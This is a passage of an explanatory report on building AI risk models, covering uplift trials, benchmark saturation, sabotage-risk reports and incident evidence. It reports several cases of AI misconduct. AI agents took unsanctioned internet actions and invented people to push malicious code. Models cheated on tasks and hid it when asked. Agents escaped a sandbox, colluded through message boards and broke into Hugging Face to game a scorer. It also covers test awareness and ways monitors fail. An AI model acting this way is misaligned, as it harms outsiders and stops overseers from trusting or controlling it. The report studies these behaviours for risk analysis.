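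METR (2026) sensibly suggests that a tester can report the score alone if it hardly changes with spending, but that the measure has to take spending into account if the score keeps rising. For a risk model, the right budget depends on the attacker in the scenario. McFadyen and colleagues point out that high-budget results show what well-resourced groups could achieve, while low-budget results are more informative about amateurs.

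That distinction is becoming somewhat less important because large token budgets are now cheap. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. The same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model gets less far on the range. Anyone can download these last two models. A fall in price changes an affordance, and therefore the risk, even if no model has become more capable.

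Tools and filters matter in the same way. In one exercise, AISI gave models internet access and switched off the developers' filters for cyber attacks to measure the models' underlying ability. Results from such a test belong in a risk model's "no mitigations" row. An analyst who applies them to the public product will overestimate the risk, and one who uses tests of the filtered product to judge what a thief could do with a stolen copy will underestimate it.

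Generous conditions can also exaggerate a capability. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers to a question and counted it as solved if any answer was right. This is realistic for breaking into a server, where the attacker sees at once whether an attempt worked, but much less so for a laboratory experiment that takes days to fail. Models may also pass by exploiting a fault in the test. Every model that AISI checked for such cheating attempted it, so someone needs to read the record of what the model did before relying on a high score.

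### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, AISI finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. This doesn't establish that models help beginners at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial on that question.

Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. They registered their statistical plan before learning who was in which group, so they could not choose the analysis that gave the most striking result. The primary endpoint was completing a whole sequence of laboratory tasks, which 5.2% of the language-model group and 6.6% of the internet-only group did.

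Those percentages amount to about four people and five people. With numbers this small, a rough calculation gives a plausible range of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio between the groups' completion rates. The trial found no sign that AI helped people finish the sequence, but it could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate.

Hong and colleagues also looked at the effect on a typical single task, where there were more successes to compare. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4. Given their statistical model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier lies between 0.74, a moderate handicap, and 2.62, a large benefit (the 95% credible interval). They made this estimate after seeing the results, so it is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a finding.

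An analyst would also have to account for how uncertainty about a single task compounds over a chain of tasks. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three unlikely steps, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 2.7. The two ends of the interval would give factors of 0.4 and 18.

The null result is evidence that access to mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to complete the work, and an expert who had assumed that it would should lower that estimate. It is weak evidence about people with some laboratory training or novices with many more months to practise, and even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

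The results differ for work done on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises a trial in which 57 novices did biology tasks on screen and performed about four times as well with language models. Much of the benefit may be lost when people move from knowing what to do to doing it by hand.

Gupta and colleagues, most of them from Amazon, ran a newer trial that also involved no physical work. Non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. One group planned with a model from the start, another used only public tools, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Comparing the groups separates the model's help in creating a plan from its help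 in improving one, which matters because a lone beginner and an organised group with a half-finished plan are different scenarios.

The model sometimes gave instructions as good as an expert's, but the study confirmed a material uplift only in the radiological domain. People with a search engine may do nearly as well, so expert-quality answers are a poor guide to uplift. The graders' estimates of a plan's success are also judgements, because nobody carried out the plans. A risk model would therefore need separate probabilities for obtaining materials, doing the work and avoiding the police.

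### From a donation to harm in a population

Persuasion trials have given clearer positive results. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Real donations are a better outcome measure than questionnaire answers because they cost people money. But giving to a charity is not a harm, and a scenario for large-scale manipulation requires several further steps. Someone has to want to manipulate a population and manage to expose it to the AI system. People have to engage with the system without being recruited by a researcher. The effect has to last until they vote or act, and it has to work on convictions they hold more firmly than their views on a charity. Opponents, who may have the same AI, have to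 fail to cancel it out. Enough people then have to change their behaviour to alter an outcome.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a campaign targets 10 million people, 2% of them have a proper conversation with the system, 5% of those change their minds, and half of the changes last until election day. The campaign would move 5,000 votes. Tripling its persuasiveness would raise that to 15,000, which could decide a close election but would make no noticeable difference in most others. Getting 20% of people to talk to the system instead of 2% would have a larger effect, so the campaign's reach may matter more than its persuasiveness. A donation experiment helps estimate only one of these numbers and can't show whether that reach is possible.

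### How quickly a trial goes out of date

AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a similar trial for cyber attacks, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave 157 people three attack chains to complete. Half of the people worked with AI and half without. AI mostly had no statistically significant effect on whether people completed a whole chain, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains.

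The details are still useful for a risk model. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among more technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions, where AI seemed to give them basic skills or the motivation to carry on. This suggests that AI may increase the number of attackers as well as their success rate, although a trial with recruited participants can't show how many people would turn to crime. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, which could mean more attempts per year if the result held up in a larger sample.

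Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. The trial therefore measured uplift with some safeguards already in place, so an analyst who subtracts the effect of refusals from its result would count that effect twice.

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with models available in April. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total, from simple prompts that contained no real cyber knowledge. Participants in the original trial had up to eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025.

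Both the model and its affordances had changed, so the retest can't show how much of the difference came from each. A chatbot gives a person commands to type, while an agent runs the commands itself, reads the results and tries again. The retest also included no novices. The researchers ran the agent themselves, and they infer that anyone able to install it could do the same. In one case a model benefited from progress that another model had left on the target, so some of the times and costs may be too low.

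Evidence on how much the user's skill matters is mixed. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analysed 2,299 chat messages and found that many teams ended up handing whole tasks to the AI. Experts got better results from this than novices because they wrote better prompts. That advantage probably shrinks as agents need less guidance.

Analysts using the extortion model should record the AI model, the tools and the date beside every estimate of uplift. An analyst who read only the May report could reasonably have entered a ratio near 1 for the harder steps, which would already have been too low. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such trials. The remedies it describes include standard task libraries and testing systems with version records. These would let researchers repeat old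 tasks with new models, as RAND did, without recruiting another 157 people each time.

### When every model passes the test

RAND's hacking challenges can now show that a model is capable, but not which of two capable models is more dangerous. The same problem affects any risk model that depends on a benchmark. Suppose SaferAI's experts estimated a loss of $90 million a year for a model that solves every task. A much better model released a year later would also solve every task, so it would get the same estimate. The estimate is then at best a lower bound on the effect of capability.

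AISI's suite of separate hacking tasks is close to this limit. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps this low token cap partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate the length of task the models can complete. The cap keeps comparisons between models possible, but an analyst shouldn't treat a capped score as an estimate of what a criminal could achieve.

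Of SaferAI's two indicators, Cybench is probably at or near its ceiling, because its exercises are much like those that RAND and AISI find current models can solve. It is less clear how close BountyBench, which uses real software flaws, is to its ceiling, because the best agent SaferAI knew of in late 2025 had found only five of them. If Cybench has saturated, current models already match the scenario that SaferAI's experts treated as hypothetical in 2025 on one of the two benchmarks.

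Testers are responding with longer and harder tests. *Introducing SOLVE+*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks, describes a way to score whole attack operations instead of single tasks. AISI has built a newer range and ran seven models on both it and an older one, for a total of 122 runs. Running the same models on both lets analysts see which scores on the new test correspond to a given score on the old one. Experts still have to estimate what the higher levels would mean for real attacks, and SaferAI's method would require another round of elicitation for each scenario.

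Saturation also strengthens Lukošiūtė and Swanda's critique. Once several models can carry out an attack on an undefended network, the differences in risk between them depend mostly on who can access them, how much a run costs and how well the targets are defended, none of which a harder benchmark measures.

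## Behavioural tests and the modelling of loss of control

In the extortion model, every chain starts with a criminal group. When people lose control of an AI system, the system itself may start the chain, for example by copying itself to an outside server or by weakening a safety test that its developer told it to write. Established methods for quantifying cyber risk don't cover this case because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, they were designed for human attackers with fairly stable habits, not for an AI system that acts on its own.

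### A chain that starts with the model

Criminals would extort money even without AI, so a risk model for extortion can estimate how much AI adds to that baseline. When an AI model sabotages its developer's research, the baseline is zero because the sabotage couldn't happen without the model. The idea of uplift therefore no longer applies, and the AI model accounts for all of the risk. The analyst also lacks the crime statistics that anchored the extortion risk model. There is a baseline above zero only when the analyst estimates how much risk one more AI model adds to a world in which rivals already run similar ones.

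Propensity takes the place of motive. The analyst counts runs (sessions in which an agent works on a task from start to finish) rather than groups and their attempts, and asks how often the model does something nobody authorised. An agent may do this without ill will, for example by leaving the area it is supposed to work in simply because the task is hard and the forbidden route works. Behavioural tests are partly meant to find out whether a model can also be the kind of adversary that threat modelling assumes, one who means harm.

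Copies of a model also fail together in a way that people don't. Suppose 1,000 employees each have an independent 0.1% chance of sabotaging their company this year. The expected number of saboteurs is one, and the chance of ten or more is below one in a million. Now suppose the company runs 1,000 copies of one model, with a 0.1% chance that training left a flaw that makes every copy sabotage its work. The expected number is still one, but there is a 99.9% chance of no sabotage and a 0.1% chance of 1,000 acts at once. This difference would appear on Kaplan and Garrick's curve but not in the expected value.

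The same flaw can disable a defence. If a second copy of the model reviews code written by the first, a fault tree will show two barriers, but the second copy may miss the same problems the first was trained to overlook.

### From a measured rate to an estimate

The simplest estimate multiplies three quantities:

uncorrected acts per year = rate per run × runs per year with the needed affordances × chance that an act goes uncorrected

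A hypothetical company's agents tamper with access controls in 6 of 600 test runs, a rate of 1%. In 20,000 of the company's 2 million agent sessions a year, the agent has a password that would let it do serious damage. Reviewers and automatic monitors miss 2% of acts of tampering, or catch them too late. The estimate is therefore 0.01 × 20,000 × 0.02, or four uncorrected acts a year. To turn this into a risk estimate, the analyst must also estimate the harm from each act.

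Most developers would hope for a cleaner result, such as no tampering in 600 runs, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no tampering in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is very close to 3/*n*. For 600 runs it is 0.5%, so the company could still expect up to two uncorrected acts a year. To support a claim of no more than one such act in a hundred years, with the other two figures unchanged, it would need 120,000 runs without tampering.

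The bound also holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. If the 600 runs consist of 20 situations repeated 30 times each, and the model always does the same thing in the same situation, the company has only 20 independent observations. The bound is then about 14%, and the ceiling rises from two acts a year to about 56.

The first and third quantities may also depend on each other, because a model that hides its behaviour from testers will probably hide it from monitors too. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the model is ordinary, misbehaving in 0.1% of runs and escaping correction 1% of the time, and a 5% chance that it is deceptive, with figures of 1% and 50%. Averaging each figure across the two cases and then multiplying gives one uncorrected act a year, whereas calculating each case separately and then averaging gives 5.2, nearly all of it from the deceptive case.

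### What the UK institute observed

Real measurements of such rates are scarce, and AISI produced one by accident. In the comparison of its older and newer cyber ranges, mentioned earlier, the agents were supposed to attack only the simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to argue for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

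The 8.2% rate (10 of 122 runs) combines seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine of those ten runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0%, with an upper bound of about 7% |

The last row doesn't show that the other five models behave better. They averaged about nine runs each, and not seeing the behaviour in nine runs is compatible with a true rate of 28%.

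Even the 21% is unreliable because, according to AISI, the 19 actions belong to a few connected lines of behaviour, mostly one sustained effort by Mythos 5. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. These runs were therefore linked by what earlier agents had left on a website, as well as by their shared training.

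The agents ran under permissive conditions, with internet access and without the developers' filters for cyber attacks (cyber classifiers). OpenAI notes in its account of the test that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt can't fully explain why agents went out of bounds, because some did so when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

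These rates therefore apply to unfiltered agents with a very hard task and an open connection. They have little bearing on a customer's chatbot but are more relevant to agents inside an AI company, where staff may give a model similar freedom and the filters may also be off.

The incident also provides some evidence on correction, which isn't especially reassuring. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July. AISI contained it within about an hour of discovery, but the worst attempt failed because a stranger was careful. If the 19 actions had been independent, the absence of harm would still be consistent with each having up to a 15% chance of causing harm.

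In September, AISI gave OpenAI's models similar opportunities in a simulation, again with the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so unclear wording can't explain all of the behaviour.

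Astra often asked for permission before acting, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company that relies on agents asking before they act would need a person to answer the requests, or at least an automated reply that clearly refuses.

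### Two tests, opposite rankings

OpenAI's own tests rank the two newer models in the opposite order. The security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of these tests, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings.

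Both sets of results can be right, because a propensity is how often a model behaves a certain way in a particular kind of situation. A model may have learned to respect boundaries that resemble those in its training and still cross an unfamiliar one. Six days after release, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which tests it had built after training and how one of them relates to training and to its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In the revision, OpenAI also warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

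An analyst building a risk model should use the rate from the test that most resembles the scenario, or a range if no test resembles it closely. Averaging AISI's 29.2% and OpenAI's 0% would give a figure for a situation that neither tested.

AISI has also measured a milder behaviour, cheating, which it defines as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to complete a task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The models often failed to admit this when asked afterwards. Monitoring that relies on an agent's own account of its work will therefore miss some of the acts that matter most.

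### Anthropic's eight pathways

Many steps separate cheating by a model from a catastrophe, and Anthropic has tried to set them out in a series of reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models as "very low, but not fully negligible", and appeared alongside an independent review by METR. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argued that experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, that an assessment of the model's behaviour found none, and that the model was not capable enough to have undermined that assessment.

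The last stage gets harder to defend as models improve. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) has separate sections on the model's ability to reason without showing its reasoning, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively.

The fullest version is the risk report of August 2026, which also deals with automated research and with chemical and biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, went through it claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe:

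| What is at stake | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Safety research | Holding back effort across many tasks; undermining particular projects |
| Future models | Leaving hidden flaws in code for a later misaligned model; poisoning training data |
| The developer's control | Escaping to run independently elsewhere; running inside the company without authorisation |
| Other organisations | Undermining research at other AI developers; undermining decisions in major governments |

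Anthropic treats misalignment as a property of what a model computes in a given context, so the same model can be misaligned in one run and not in another. A computation counts as misaligned only if a reasonable, fully informed person would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model. It must also be able to influence the output, and it can't be an honest mistake.

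The report then sorts misalignment into three groups. Some is already known. Some may be unknown but pervasive, appearing across a broad range of inputs. The rest may be unknown and context-dependent, appearing only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each group, the risk is the probability that the misalignment exists, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that nobody prevents. This formula is much like the one in the invented example above, but Anthropic fills it in with terms such as "low" and "somewhat likely".

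Anthropic gives known misalignment a low rating because the harm so far has been limited. It considers the unknown pervasive kind very unlikely, since tests and training should have revealed it, and is less confident about the context-dependent kind. Much of this assessment depends on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In tests, they are bad at reasoning opaquely, at leaving things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. The report acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were false.

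Anthropic argues that a model's deliberate holding back of effort would probably be discovered over time and is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. It also expects to detect and deal with a model that escapes or sets itself up inside the company. The general argument across these pathways is that a model would have to try, or at least plan, many times and would get caught at least once. If monitors have an independent 5% chance of catching each attempt, they have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one in a hundred. But if the model acts only where no monitor is running, repeated attempts do not make detection more likely.

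### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. The accompanying *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) restated that an earlier and broadly more capable model, Claude Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk, and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. The full rating, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 5*, was "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Anthropic's August risk report, published between the system cards for Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, raised the company's broad estimate to "low".

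According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for rating the risk "low" rather than "very low". As Mowshowitz summarises it, the claims in Anthropic's report still lead to a "very low" risk from the eight pathways, but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. In the Code of Practice's terms, this is closer to widening the safety margin than to raising the central estimate. The two ratings also cover different models, since the August report includes the unreleased "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

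It makes sense that the incidents had this effect, because the case for a low risk depends heavily on Anthropic noticing misbehaviour, and the company had failed to notice some. During cyber evaluations, its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and broke into real systems in three cases. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic discovered this only through a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

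Three in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, compared with one in 12 for AISI's 122 runs. The two figures shouldn't be treated as measures of the same propensity, because many of the 141,006 runs may have given the agent no reason to go online. To estimate that propensity, an analyst would have to count only the runs in which leaving the test looked useful.

Anthropic has since searched its records more widely. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed them. The search found the four incidents Anthropic knew of by then and nothing else as serious. This result is useful, but the reviewing model could share a blind spot with the models under review. The post does not cover the transcripts from AISI's incident, which Anthropic planned to assess separately.

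### Outside reviews of the argument

Mowshowitz agrees with much of the report. He thinks models probably lack strong covert capabilities for now and that testers would probably have noticed pervasive misalignment. He also prefers "low" to "very low" because the argument is so uncertain. His objections are mostly about what follows if one of the report's assumptions fails.

Anthropic considers itself somewhat likely to limit the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz disagrees, because Anthropic would already have failed to detect such misalignment if it existed. The invented example has the same dependence, since the deceptive model accounted for nearly all the uncorrected acts.

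He also doubts that the eight pathways represent the other ways things could go wrong. Anthropic knew the list when it designed its defences, so good defences against those eight are only weak evidence that the defences would work against others. The threat model also concentrates on intentional harm, whereas most of what he saw in OpenAI's recent failures was incidental damage by agents pursuing something else. This second objection seems more serious, because the agents in AISI's incident were trying to solve the exercise, and their behaviour as AISI describes it can be explained without a hidden long-term goal.

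A short test before deployment can also miss worrying behaviour. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using Mythos Preview more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. Long tasks on networked machines are hard to reproduce in a day. The institute still wants tests before release but would put more weight on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue.

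Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the August report. It had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote, and he recommended that it request one next time.

### When a model recognises the test

All of these estimates rest on the assumption that models behave in tests roughly as they would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, weakens that assumption. Touzet and colleagues doubted that behaviour in a laboratory could give much certainty about behaviour in other settings, and the problem is worse when a model can tell a test from real use.

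A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it expects to be watched, or worse because it concludes that nothing it does is real. In the four incidents Anthropic reviewed, Claude's instructions falsely described its environment as a simulation without internet access. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. AISI considers test awareness the main limitation of its results from the September simulations.

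Suppose the invented company's 600 runs produced no tampering, but the model recognised 480 of them as tests. Only the other 120 runs are then evidence about unobserved behaviour, so the upper bound on the tampering rate rises from 0.5% to 2.5%, and the ceiling rises from two uncorrected acts a year to ten. If the model recognised every run, the test would set no upper limit.

Anthropic says in its report that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz replies that awareness would undermine them much more if a model were dangerously misaligned, because such a model would have the strongest reason to behave well under observation. He seems right, because the share of tests that an ordinary model recognises is a poor guide to the share that a deceptive model would recognise and exploit.

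To check whether a model suspects it is being tested, evaluators read the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI calls written reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded "verbalized metagaming". Reading a model's reasoning reveals only the suspicions it writes down, and OpenAI acknowledges that auditors also need other techniques.

Evaluators also try to make tests look real, which is difficult when the model can investigate its surroundings. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed environment and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent worked out AISI's name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

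Past incidents are a good source of realistic situations, and AISI found them valuable for testing Astra. Tests based on them can show whether a new model repeats an old failure, but AISI considers it an urgent and unsolved problem to find failures that no earlier model has shown. Developers can also train on a published incident, and a good result on a similar test is then weaker evidence that the model behaves safely.

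Closely monitored internal use avoids much of the problem because the work is real, but mistakes then have real consequences, so evaluators have to decide how much freedom to allow. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI later ran a harder network test with the internet off. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra all 11 that finished, although a setup error had given both more access to the simulated network than AISI intended. Turning off the internet protects outsiders, but the test then can't show whether an agent would look for help online.

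## What incidents and deployed use show

Incidents and records of how people use a model after release provide evidence from outside the conditions that testers choose. Analysts can use this evidence to set base rates, find scenarios they had missed and check earlier estimates.

A base rate is how often something happens in general, before the analyst adjusts for a particular case. In the extortion example, police and insurance records might supply the baseline of 12 successful attacks a year. Frequency matters much less when the analyst is looking for missing scenarios, because the analyst can add a scenario to the list after one well-documented case shows that the chain of events is possible.

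A single incident can also change an estimate greatly. Suppose an analyst sees a 90% chance that a certain kind of incident happens about once a century and a 10% chance that it happens about once a year. If one happens in the following year, the probability of the higher rate rises to about 80%. If none happens, it falls to about 4%, so the analyst's overall view changes little.

### What the record leaves out

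Incident records include only the attacks that someone noticed. Careful attackers are harder to notice than careless ones, so the recorded cases probably make attackers look less skilled than they are.

Disclosure is also selective. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that developers publicise good examples but not failures. A company that reveals a risk before it has a fix may face legal claims or damage to its reputation, which gives it a reason to keep quiet.

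Evidence about a model goes out of date within months, because developers replace it and users switch to others. After a serious incident, the developer may also shut the model down. OpenAI did this with the research model behind most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The shutdown was a sensible precaution, but it prevented outside investigators from running new tests on the model, though they could still read its records.

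### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit a particular flaw in a program. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many of them got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Two reports on the attack appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on six days at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

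**Capability.** The agents found previously unknown software flaws, combined them with other people's login credentials and kept going for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. A test of one agent would therefore have underestimated what the group could do.

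**Propensity.** OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Training had also rewarded some agents for cheating and for probing systems they had no legitimate reason to access, and OpenAI found that such probing increased during one training run. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents knew that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help their fellow agents cheat.

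The reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI used no such check. The difference affects the choice of safeguard, because removing the solutions from Hugging Face would not have removed the second motive.

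**Affordances.** OpenAI had switched off its filters for cyber attacks to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for several days. They all got software packages from one internal server, where agents discovered they could leave messages for each other.

Hugging Face users had left working credentials on public websites, and the company's system for processing datasets also had flaws. The benchmark contained tasks that were probably impossible. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

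### Why a rate per run would mislead

About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents (Wijk and colleagues say only "tens of thousands"), about 2.3% of them took part. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing joined in, so whether an agent took part depended mostly on whether it found the board. Treating 2.3% as each agent's independent chance of joining would therefore be badly misleading.

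The 700 agents also produced one incident, not 700. The useful probabilities for a risk model are that a batch of agents finds a way to communicate, and that a group that can communicate turns to an outside target. There is only one observation of each, from July 2026, so neither probability can be estimated reliably yet.

### The barriers that failed

| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Blocking the internet | Agents got out through the package server in May, and again by another route in July |
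| Keeping agents apart | The shared server let them exchange messages and files |
| Monitoring at OpenAI | An alert on 27 June led staff to the message board, but they let the evaluation continue |
| Repairs at OpenAI | OpenAI replaced the server on 6 July, and agents had a new message board by 8 July |
| Hugging Face's internal controls | Agents spread from one machine to several clusters of machines |
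| Hugging Face's detection | The company noticed the intrusion and locked out the remaining agents on 13 July |

The first two barriers both depended on the package server, though they look separate on a diagram. A fault tree that treated them as independent would have given much too low a probability of both failing. OpenAI now says that its controls must be independent of one another.

The repair addressed an affordance without changing the propensity to leave notes. Replacing the server erased the old messages, but OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the earlier board. Agents from that model soon found a new way to leave notes.

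Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs or failed to act on them. An internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet as early as May. Incident-response leaders did not understand the board's significance when they restarted the evaluations on 7 July. An event tree for this case therefore needs separate branches for whether an alarm sounds, whether someone understands it, and whether that person stops the run.

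OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the attack. Its investigation began with an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, and that alert concerned different activity inside OpenAI's own systems. The two companies established the connection the next day. The search that followed found that agents had also used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, during unrelated work. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion in July, both episodes might still be undiscovered.

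### The harm, and how much of it was luck

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the evaluation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no tampering with public models or datasets. The company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, but the disclosure does not state the cost, so an analyst cannot enter the harm in a risk model that measures harm in euros.

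The defences also do not deserve all the credit for preventing a worse outcome. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped simultaneously, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably killed them. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. An analyst estimating severity should therefore consider what the agents would have done if they had run for another day.

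Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers. Few risk models would include this problem. They usually count such filters as a hindrance to attackers, but they should also account for the time defenders can lose because of them.

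The evidence on the attack has limits. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine and had the right to redact non-public information, although they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. Their investigation did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training, so analysts depend on OpenAI's account of both. They also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts, and they warn that it may have described the agents too charitably. METR had called for broader investigations that would also examine whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

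### How much of the chain risk models had covered

Published risk models had covered the middle of this chain much better than its beginning. Credential theft and movement through a network are standard steps in SaferAI's cyber models. Elastic, which sells security software, calls the attack's path familiar and says its detection rules already cover such behaviour. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for the individual steps.

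However, the nine models by Murray and colleagues all start with the number of human attackers and how many attempts each one makes in a year. Nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face, so both the number of attackers and the estimated loss would be zero.

Work on loss of control came closer but did not describe this chain either. The Code of Practice lists two elements of the chain, "lawlessness" and collusion with other AI systems, as propensities. Chin's pathways for cyber offence and sudden loss of control each involve a single AI agent. Anthropic's eight pathways, published a month after the attack, include escape and the undermining of research at other developers, but not a mass break-in by agents trying to get a better test score. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her and called it a major warning shot.

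According to Jackson and colleagues, workshop participants generally agreed that analysts should revise a risk model when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. After July, a revision should at least include a node for whether the agents can communicate and a chain that starts with a developer's own test runs.

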